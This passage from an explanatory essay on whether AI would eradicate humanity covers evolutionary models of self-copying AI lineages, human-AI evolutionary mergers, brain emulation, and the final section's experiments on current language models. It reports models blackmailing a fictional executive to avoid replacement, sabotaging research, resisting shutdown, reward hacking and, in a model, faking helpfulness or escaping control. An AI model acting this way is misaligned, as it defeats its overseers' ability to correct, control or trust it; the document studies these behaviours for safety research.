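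Suppose p = 0.02, c = 0.1, targeting is perfect and no lineage can restore itself. Fifty generations will contain one shock on average. A lineage that never helps loses all its copies in the shock. A lineage that always helps keeps its copies but grows 10 per cent less in each of the other 49 generations. If only a fifth of a lineage's copies help, it loses four-fifths of its copies in the shock, but its growth in normal generations falls by only 2 per cent. It ends up about thirteen times as large as the lineage that always helps, since 0.2 × 0.98⁴⁹ is about 0.074 and 0.9⁴⁹ is about 0.0057.

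Because growth compounds, selection in the long run favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. When humans offer restoration but no other rewards, and choose better than blindly, the winning lineage has

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(capacity ratio)/(2s − 1)

Negative results count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second term lowers the result because humans restore some self-directed copies by mistake, and the third lowers it because the lineage can partly recover on its own. Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude supplied some of the paper's derivations, but anyone who knows calculus can check this one by setting the derivative of average log growth to zero.

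With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives these aligned shares:

| Targeting accuracy | Capacity ratio 0 | Capacity ratio 0.05 | Capacity ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the best conditions, four-fifths of what the machines do is still self-directed. Even a lineage that depends entirely on people will not help them if targeting is less than about 85.5 per cent accurate. With perfect targeting, helping disappears once the capacity ratio reaches about 0.2, long before the machines can manage without people.

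People could also reward helpful copies in normal times, with money or hardware. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's usual earnings, selection favours helping all the time if (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9) and c = 0.1, a reward of 12.5 per cent would be enough. Soybean plants do something similar with the bacteria that supply nitrogen to their roots. The plant cuts the oxygen supply to root nodules that provide little nitrogen. Regular rewards look much more promising than waiting for a disaster, and people already choose which AI products to pay for.

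The insurance effect relies on copies acting independently, so that some help while others do not, but copies of one model may behave alike. Lo and Zhao find that if a whole lineage always acts together, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-restoration, it favours complete helpfulness only if targeting is more than 99.4 per cent accurate.

### How the machines' need for people could fade

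A lineage might spend some of its earnings on its own backups instead of on helping people. In the model, as long as a given amount of spending yields more recovery through human goodwill than through backups, selection favours helping and no spending on backups. Once backups yield more, helping suddenly stops altogether.

AI can also become less dependent on humans without any new technology. If the number of human repairers is limited, each copy gets less of their help as copies multiply, and its ability to restore itself becomes relatively more important. When AI can keep growing without human help, this dilution of human help eventually ends alignment for good.

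Human targeting has a weakness too, because checking which systems really help takes time and money. Suppose careful people judge perfectly and everyone else restores copies at random. With p and c as before and no self-restoration, selection produces no alignment until 71 per cent of people are careful. If everybody benefits equally from better machines, careful people do the checking for no extra gain, so in the model they leave fewer descendants and die out. Careful checking can survive if it benefits the checkers themselves enough, but only once enough people do it.

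This is the least convincing part of the model, because carefulness in the model spreads only from parents to children. Few diners inspect restaurant kitchens, but their taxes pay for inspectors who do it for everybody. A government could check AI systems in the same way. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real responses depend on institutions they left out.

### Penalties and what happens when they end

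While people still control copying, as in a breeder scenario, they can refuse to copy systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao consider machines that can respond by helping, faking helpfulness or escaping to computers that people do not control. In their example, helping reduces a copy's successors by 10 per cent, faking by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and the people inspecting the machines are wrong one time in ten.

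In this example, a penalty that removes 10 per cent of a condemned copy's successors is too weak to stop self-directed behaviour. Real helpfulness does best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. At 90 per cent, faking does best, because the inspectors wrongly condemn a tenth of the honest copies, and honest copies lose more successors to a penalty that large than they would by faking. More accurate inspectors could safely impose heavier penalties.

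If control later ends and people restore machines indiscriminately, helpful lineages quickly shrink relative to unhelpful ones. For example, if helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation, and fifty AI generations pass in each human one, the ratio of a lineage that always helps to one that never does falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within a single human generation.

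The decline can be much slower if human restoration still favours some helpfulness. In simulations of three such cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87 per cent during the first human generation after control ended, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run level. In one case that level was 20 per cent, below the one-third share that humans needed to survive under the assumptions. Machines could therefore behave well for centuries while selection slowly made them dangerous.

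### Whether some help is enough

Selection sets the aligned share by what helps the machines to spread, which may not be what people need. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, self-directed activity makes it shrink, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can strengthen without limit, and AI can outgrow us without our help, humanity survives only if the aligned share is greater than

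harm / (benefit + harm)

where "benefit" is the effect of one unit of aligned activity and "harm" is the effect of one unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, more than half of what the machines do must be aligned. At the 20 per cent share in the table, each unit of help would have to do more than four times as much good as a self-directed unit does harm. At 8 per cent, it would have to do about twelve times as much.

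Machines that cannot restore themselves at all are less dangerous, even if they are mostly self-directed. As the number of people falls, they can restore fewer machines, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The machines then do less harm, and the human population recovers. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such machines cannot drive humanity to extinction. This supports Butler's conjecture more as a claim about human survival than about machines' kindness.

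With self-restoration, chance can decide whether humans survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point. As the human population grew, helping humans became more worthwhile, but as the AI population grew, it did more damage. In 52 per cent of the simulations, the aligned share of AIs rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human survival. Early shocks helped humans by holding back the machines.

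All of these grim results assume that self-directed activity harms people, which the model does not show. If such activity did no harm, humans would survive even if no machine ever gave up anything for them. The assumption is also less natural than it sounds, because a self-directed copy has to earn its resources somehow. A translation program that spends all its revenue on copying itself still gives its customers translations they were willing to pay for. A program that lived by fraud would harm people, and even honest programs could do so if there were enough of them to use up the electricity and land that people need. The net effect would depend on markets and laws, which the model does not represent.

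Nobody has good estimates for the other quantities either. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose as illustrations, with no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward of 20 per cent in normal times raised this to 36.4 per cent, and assuming more favourable ranges for four of the quantities, without rewards, raised it to 99.7 per cent. They warn that these figures are not real-world probabilities. Because the results depend so heavily on the assumed values, the model can predict little until somebody measures them.

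### Merging into one evolutionary unit

People may also come to depend on AI. Lo and Zhao point out that when AI rarely fails, keeping up the skills to manage without it takes a lot of effort and seldom helps, so selection may leave too few people able to restrain the machines. Some biologists think such mutual dependence could make humans and AI parts of a single evolving unit.

This has happened before, in the major evolutionary transitions. Genes that once copied themselves separately became parts of chromosomes. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, combined to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Single cells gave rise to bodies, and some insects gave rise to colonies. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes these transitions from changes that only affect how information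 is stored or passed on. In the transitions he describes, the new whole must itself vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble it. A beehive qualifies because hives produce new hives, whereas a country may expand or absorb its neighbours but does not produce daughter countries that resemble it.

The parts of such a whole lose much of their independence, but they sometimes work against the whole, as when cells in a body go back to multiplying for themselves and cancer begins. Conflict is easier to contain when the parts are close relatives, as the cells of a body are. Biologists call a transition between close relatives fraternal, and one between unrelated partners, like the two microbes, egalitarian. Rainey thinks a fraternal transition that turned human groups into something like beehives is extremely unlikely. He thinks a merger between people and AI, which would be egalitarian, could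 happen soon.

It is hard to explain how any such transition begins. Reproduction is complicated, so it presumably evolved through natural selection, but selection cannot act on groups until they reproduce. Rainey's answer is that the surroundings can at first cause groups to reproduce, which he calls ecological scaffolding. For example, bacteria might form mats around separate reeds in a pond. When one mat dies, a cell from another drifts over and starts a new mat that resembles its source. The mats now have parents and offspring, although the bacteria have evolved no way of reproducing as a group.

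Rainey's laboratory tested a version of this idea with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers started 60 small communities with equal numbers of each strain. Every 48 hours, they discarded half of the communities and used samples from each survivor to start two new ones. The faster-growing green strain took over every community within 35 rounds when they picked the survivors at random, but both strains persisted when they kept the communities with the most even mixture. Selection imposed from outside can therefore preserve a partnership even when one member grows faster. The experiment did not show the strains coming to depend on each other, though Rainey expects this to happen, based on theoretical models.

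#### What would have to be inherited

For people and AI, the rule could be a law giving every child an AI device loaded with what the parents' devices had learned from them. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If these differences affected how many children people had, selection could act on the combination of genes and AI. The AI would not need to enter anyone's DNA. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. Rainey thinks that continued selection would make people increasingly dependent on what they inherited. He also worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what passes from parent to child.

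One objection is that hammers are also passed from one generation to the next and affect how people live. Rainey replies that a hammer cannot learn from its owner and change its behaviour in response.

His own remarks about human microbes raise a harder problem. He says that a person and their microbes would evolve as a unit if every baby got its microbes from its mother and none arrived later from elsewhere. Commercial AI is far from meeting this condition. A company can send the same update to hundreds of millions of people in a day, which removes many of the differences between families that selection would need. A family might also replace its software dozens of times within one human generation of 25 to 30 years.

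*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which AI spreads through society as one connected system and does not copy itself. Bownds (2025), whose blog reproduces this description, takes the paper to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of cultures and AI.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, concedes that an AI of this kind would not be enough by itself. It could change which people thrive, but the combination of people and AI would have no offspring. For the combination to reproduce, either AI lineages that reproduce would have to become tied to human ones, as the lineages of the two ancient microbes became tied to each other, or children would have to inherit AI from their parents.

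This might happen sooner in businesses than in families. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it into a new firm, which would hire new people and resemble the original. Such firms could reproduce in months, and Rainey expects that they would select and keep staff who complied with the AI's decisions.

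Even a successful merger might not create a superintelligence. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that something can be an individual for the purposes of evolution without being a single mind. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's first paper, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others it covers. The merger argument describes how a transition could happen, but it falls well short of showing that evolution requires one.

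#### Who would be in charge

The two microbes became unequal partners. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and controls its activity. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a 2025 statement on the work by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible future that would put humans in the mitochondrion's place, providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the hub for information.

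Having built the AI would not keep us in control. Rainey's 2026 paper argues that once selection acts on the whole, control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate the rest, regardless of which came first. If AI took control this way, humans would not go extinct, since they would still be necessary and perhaps numerous. Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, says in the institute's statement that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole can still discard its parts, as healthy cells routinely do when they destroy mitochondria that no longer work well.

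## How a machine could come to have human motives

The eradication claim rests on the assumption that minds like ours push aside or kill weaker rivals when it benefits them. Whether a human-like machine would do so depends on which human motives it had and how it acquired them. People can be violent, ambitious and fiercely loyal to their own side, but they also help strangers. A machine might acquire some of these tendencies without the others.

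### What people inherited

In 2016, the Spanish ecologist José María Gómez and his colleagues estimated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species in 1,024 mammal species and about 600 human populations. They predicted from our position in the mammal family tree that other humans should cause about 2 per cent of human deaths, according to Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence*. They inferred a similar figure for the ancestor we share with other primates, which suggests that human violence has ancient evolutionary origins. But Gómez told the magazine that evolutionary history is "not a total straitjacket", and actual levels of violence have varied over time and between political systems.

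The 2 per cent figure includes infanticide and cannibalism as well as fights between adults, so a species whose males kill infants can score as high as one whose groups raid each other. In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) separated these acts in 100 kinds of wild, group-living primates, including humans. Where adults kill adults from other groups, they are also more likely to kill infants and to kill adults in their own group. Mild aggression, such as threats and chases, was only weakly related to killing. The data on killing show only whether it had ever happened in a species, not how often. A comparison between species also can't settle how a single mind works, but it gives some reason to doubt that competitiveness and killing always occur together.

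Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist, distinguishes reactive aggression, which is an emotional response to a threat (as in a bar fight), from proactive aggression, which is a planned attack for some reward. According to *Honor in the Wild*, he thinks that growing self-control made our ancestors less prone to reactive aggression and better at the proactive kind.

In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham assumes that our ancestors lived, like chimpanzees and gorillas, in groups led by an alpha male who had beaten the others in single combat. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) proposes that coalitions then began to plan killings of antisocial individuals. Several people who ambush a bully run little risk, and no other vertebrate is known to kill in this way. Over at least 12,000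 generations, such killings would have favoured people who controlled their tempers and got on with their group. The idea is hard to test because skeletons can show that human faces became smaller but not why groups executed people.

If Wrangham is right, human kindness and cruelty partly share an origin. People readily cooperate with strangers they regard as members of their own cultural group, and toddlers will pick up a dropped object for an adult they have just met. Genocides also depend on loyalty and on the cooperation of thousands of people. A machine with human group loyalty might defend humanity or attack it, depending on whom it regarded as its own group.

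The desire for status does not always lead to violence either. Anthropologists distinguish dominance, which people gain by intimidating others, from prestige, which others freely give to those whose skills they admire. A machine that wanted prestige among humans would need humans to admire it. Among bonobos, which are among our closest relatives, a male usually reaches the top through his mother's support, and he may not outrank the leading female.

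### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would carry over more human motives than any other method. A faithful copy of a person's brain would have that person's temper, loyalties and ambitions, including motives that nobody understands well enough to program.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal processes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none.

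An emulation would have human motives only if it reproduced the parts of the brain that cause them. Fear, hunger and attachment depend partly on hormones and on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how many neurons respond at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models mostly omit neuromodulation, and that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. An emulation that copied a person's neural wiring accurately but got the chemistry wrong might reason well but not care about the people that person loved.

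#### How far emulation has come

No existing model of an animal's brain has all the components that a real emulation would need, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a co-author of the 2025 report. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, researchers have recorded the activity of only about half of them at once.

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published a model containing the wiring of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. When they simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, and said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit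 fly* noted that the brain model was based on the earlier published work, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which it called the largest brain map to date. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not each connection's exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. In some demonstrations, an added program had learned the task, and the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

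In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. A model can therefore behave like an animal without working like one. Similarly, kind behaviour from a supposed copy of a person would be weak evidence that the copy had the person's motives.

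Human brains are much further off. The largest piece that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has.

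Cost is another obstacle. In recent work on young zebrafish, mapping and checking a neuron cost roughly $100, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 each, the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. According to the Asimov Press essay, new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost more than $120 billion. The essay still describes a human emulation as likely within the next few decades. By then, AI built in other ways may have advanced much further.

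#### How the order of discoveries affects the risk

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

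Since 2014, computers have improved faster than brain mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern processor can already do the arithmetic for a simplified model of a whole mouse brain in real time, though it lacks the memory. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is only about 0.2 per cent of the whole. If mapping is the last problem to be solved, emulations may arrive when computers can already run many of them very fast, which is the abrupt change that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid.

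They think the risk also depends on computer security. If owners can protect their computing time from thieves, emulation is comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and open research might make matters worse.

### Borrowing the brain's methods

Engineers could copy the way a brain learns without copying any particular person's brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, fear and the desire for company. Its signals mark some results as good and others as bad, and the learning part adapts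 to produce more of the good ones.

On this account, engineers could build the learning part and give it quite different drives, so a machine would not automatically have human motives. Byrnes finds this worrying because the machine could have a human talent for planning but no compassion or guilt, rather like a psychopath. He wants researchers to find out how human social instincts work so that engineers could include them, perhaps leaving out jealousy.

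Byrnes may be separating the brain's learning part from its built-in preferences too sharply. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that genes fix much of an animal's wiring before it learns anything, which is why a foal can stand soon after birth. If the learning part of the human brain also has built-in preferences, engineers who copied it closely could reproduce some of them without noticing.

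Writers also disagree about whether emulation research would help people build such machines. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats the brain's algorithms as dangerous knowledge, because others could use them to build AI that destroys the world. It allows that an emulation project might be worth the risk if another group had already discovered those algorithms, since the project would then add little dangerous knowledge. In a discussion reported in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the emulation researchers Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, because people could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms, much as they can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. But if researchers must learn which details matter to make a faithful copy, they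 may discover more about how the brain works than Koene and Sandberg expect.

### Learning from human writing

Language models learn from what people have written, although they don't take their wiring or drives from the brain. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that they absorb human values from this writing. For example, a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost never add "OK", because few authors would.

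Heylighen also thinks that such a model's values can't be separated from its intelligence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 words, and no computer could compare them all. A language model avoids the problem by considering only continuations that seem plausible in context, and human values affect which continuations seem plausible. He argues that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

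But a plausible continuation isn't always a kind one. People also write ransom notes, war plans and novels narrated by murderers, and a model trained on such texts learns how they continue. In a story about a coup, the plausible next step may be arresting the president. Heylighen expects decent answers to prevail because published writing mostly condemns crime, and because developers use human feedback to discourage bad answers. This may work well in familiar situations, but it depends on the texts and feedback the model learned from.

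Like the diary, the text a model learns from records what people did and how they explained it, but much less of what went on in their brains. A model can therefore learn a great deal about jealousy without having anything that works like jealousy. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they also act on such motives.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it does not determine what the goal is. In humans it comes with a desire to outdo rivals because we evolved through competition. Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued similarly in *Scientific American* in 2019 that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate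 others.

Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but they live mostly alone, with no troop to lead. This supports the view that intelligence does not require an interest in ruling a group. Male orangutans still fight over females, however, and natural selection can produce competition in animals of any intelligence.

Heylighen traces such drives to natural selection. A living thing has to keep taking in food and repairing itself or it dies, so selection has favoured animals with internal signals that steer them away from danger in time. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill the animal. Because animals also compete for food and mates, many evolved a drive to outrank their rivals.

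A language model does not maintain itself in this way. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the power. Developers and customers select models for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes the models submissive. He worries more that they will flatter people, and says that chatbots have already encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more afraid of AI than Pinker or Heylighen, but he also warns against reading human motives into machines. His example, in a 2008 book chapter, is old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found women attractive and assumed that an alien would too. People can often guess what others feel by imagining themselves in their place, because human brains have much the same design, but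 this method can fail badly with a mind of a different design.

Humans are quick to see minds where there are none. One reason, according to Heylighen, is that it was safer for our ancestors to imagine an enemy in the bushes than to overlook one. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Some users became attached to it and asked to talk to it in private.

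Yudkowsky's warning means that we can't assume a machine would resent serving us or be grateful to us for building it. He still expects most superintelligences to be dangerous, because of instrumental convergence, which does not require human feelings.

#### How human motives could return

Pinker's argument is strongest for the machines least like us. An emulation would have the drives that natural selection gave the brain it copied, so building it without evolution would not make it safe. A machine with brain-like learning would have whatever drives its builders gave it, and they might choose competitive ones if these helped it win contracts or battles.

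Heylighen says that language models absorb human values from text, but that nothing in their training would give them a desire for power. These claims seem to conflict. People have praised conquerors in writing as well as condemned them, so if text can pass on kindness, it could presumably pass on ambition too. If he answered that models acquire only preferences about what to write, with no drive behind them, the same would be true of their kindness, and we could not rely on it to restrain a powerful machine.

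His description of a program that is active only when it answers a prompt also fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours toward a goal. In the ecosystem scenario, selection could favour the self-preservation that designers had left out.

### Giving an ordinary person great power

Some people hope that human motives would make a machine safer. The Asimov Press essay says its writer first became interested in emulation because AI based on our brains might share our values, but has since become less certain of this. The hope is reasonable, because a copy of a decent person would already understand many things that people care about but cannot fully explain to a machine.

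But the copy would be in a situation no person has been in. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. People's loyalties can change a great deal over a few decades, and nobody knows how they would change over centuries. Conversation with an ordinary human would also seem extremely slow to the copy, since a ten-second reply would seem to take almost three hours.

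#### Copies that act as one

Copying emulated human minds could change how they behave even if each copy kept its original motives. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. A member of the group would accept deletion because an almost identical copy would carry on, whereas a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would object.

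Not everyone would see this as death. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers believed or leaned toward believing that people would survive if a machine destroyed their bodies and built identical ones elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a cause.

Competition would favour these groups. Shulman expects owners to keep making copies until an emulation earns only enough to rent the computer it runs on. Suppose this rent is $10 a day, and ordinary emulations earn exactly that while members of a self-sacrificing group earn $11. The group can offer $10.50 for each computer and still make a profit, but ordinary emulations can no longer afford the rent. Laws could prevent this in one country, but a country without them might then grow much faster.

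Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary people, a 90 per cent chance of death is a strong reason not to attack. A group of copies could replace its losses and might regard them as routine. Copying could therefore remove the effect of the fear of death, one of the human motives that make war less likely.

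The same unity could also prevent wars. Two such groups that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they retained no secrets. But Shulman warns that a government staffed by identical, loyal copies could enforce a permanent tyranny.

#### Who would restrain them

Copying one person also concentrates the risk of choosing badly. Suppose that one person in a hundred would abuse great power. If a million different people share the power equally, about 10,000 of them would abuse it, and the other 990,000 could restrain them. If a million copies of one randomly chosen person hold the power instead, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them would abuse it and a 1 per cent chance that all of them would, with nobody among them to restrain the rest.

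Shulman suggests carefully choosing the first emulations for benevolence. Testers could put copies through staged situations and inspect the software directly, which they could not do with a human candidate for office. This should reduce the risk, though a copy might behave differently once it knew nobody could switch it off.

If Wrangham is right, human self-control evolved in groups where a few determined people could kill any bully. A million fast copies of a human-like mind that agreed with one another would be in much less danger from such a coalition. Fear of punishment is not the only reason people behave well, and some leaders have given up power they could have kept. But humans did not evolve with power on this scale, so a person's ordinary decency is limited evidence of how they would use it.

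Someone who abused this power would not necessarily want everyone dead. Tyrants usually want subjects, and the copies might still love the original's family and friends. Domination fits what we know of human motives better than extermination does. The copies would be most likely to kill people if they came to see humanity as an enemy group, for example because they feared that people would delete them. They could then plan an attack calmly, as in what Wrangham calls proactive aggression.

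The copies might also stop being human-like. Shulman warns that competition could push owners to alter emulations to make them more productive, even at the risk of insanity or a change in values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also says emulation is not a stable resting point, though she thinks it may help people build safe AI. A benevolent first copy would therefore help most if it used its early influence to limit how people, or other copies, could alter its successors.

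## What experiments and incidents show about motives in current AI systems

Nobody can yet run an emulated human mind, but researchers can easily run language models and have put them in many situations where a person might cheat, threaten someone or favour their own side. The results help show whether learning from human writing is enough to give a machine the motives that the eradication claim assumes. Researchers usually use "motives" to mean the goals that best predict a model's behaviour, and these experiments cannot show whether the model feels anything.

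### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model reads a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be part of a word). If the model gives the actual next word a probability of p, its error is −ln p, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and 0.1 for 90 per cent. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce this error. Predicting the next line of a detective novel is easier for a model that can tell what sort of person is speaking, so models learn to write in the voices of many different characters.

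A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of conversations in which an assistant gives helpful and honest answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which human raters or an automatic test reward good answers. But the test may reward the wrong thing. If it checks a program the model wrote on only ten known inputs, a program that stores the ten right answers will pass. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

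This process suggests different explanations for harmful behaviour. Suppose a model is solving maths problems, receives a message that it will soon be shut down, and resists. It may be imitating a character, because the scene resembles stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. If so, changing the AI's name or the tone of the scene should change what it does.

The model may instead have learned to try to complete its tasks, because training rewarded finishing the problems. If so, it should stop readily once stopping is clearly part of the task, and it should not matter to the model whether anyone switches it on again.

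Or the model may resist shutdown because it has worked out that it can't reach its goal if it is switched off. It should then resist most when nobody else would pursue that goal, and accept shutdown when this serves the goal better. More than one explanation can also apply, since a model could get its goal from training and its plan from a novel.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published tests with Anthropic in which a model handled the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was going to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

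*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's follow-up by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), considers several possible causes of the blackmail. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other skills might have encouraged it. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in safety training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the test the model worked on its own with an email account. The researchers think it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story.

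Two findings support this view. In a related test, where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI that did not involve blackmail, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

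The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes further than this evidence. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not remove the bad ones, and they call science fiction only the most likely source. They also found that reinforcement learning improved behaviour, which they take as evidence that rewards did not cause the blackmail. But they used tasks that train harmlessness in that experiment, so it is weak evidence about whether training in programming or other work made blackmail more likely.

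Teaching Sonnet 4 reasons for good conduct reduced its misbehaviour more than just showing it examples of good conduct. The model originally misbehaved an average of 22 per cent of the time in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people about their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

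In the blackmail test, the models' written reasoning seems to move from a goal to the means of achieving it. One model, given the goal of serving American interests, wrote that shutdown would end its ability to do so and that the affair was its most effective leverage. But this could also be imitation, since a scheming computer in a novel would justify itself in the same way. The reasoning a model writes before it acts also may not be what caused the action.

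### Refusing to stop

In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a test much like the maths example. Thirteen models worked through a list of problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

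Clearer instructions greatly reduced the rate. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, it fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Explaining that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and putting shutdown above every other instruction lowered it to 2 per cent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. A person who wanted to live would resist harder on hearing this. The results suggest that the models had been trying to finish the maths, though they might also have had a weak tendency toward self-preservation that a clear order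 overrode.

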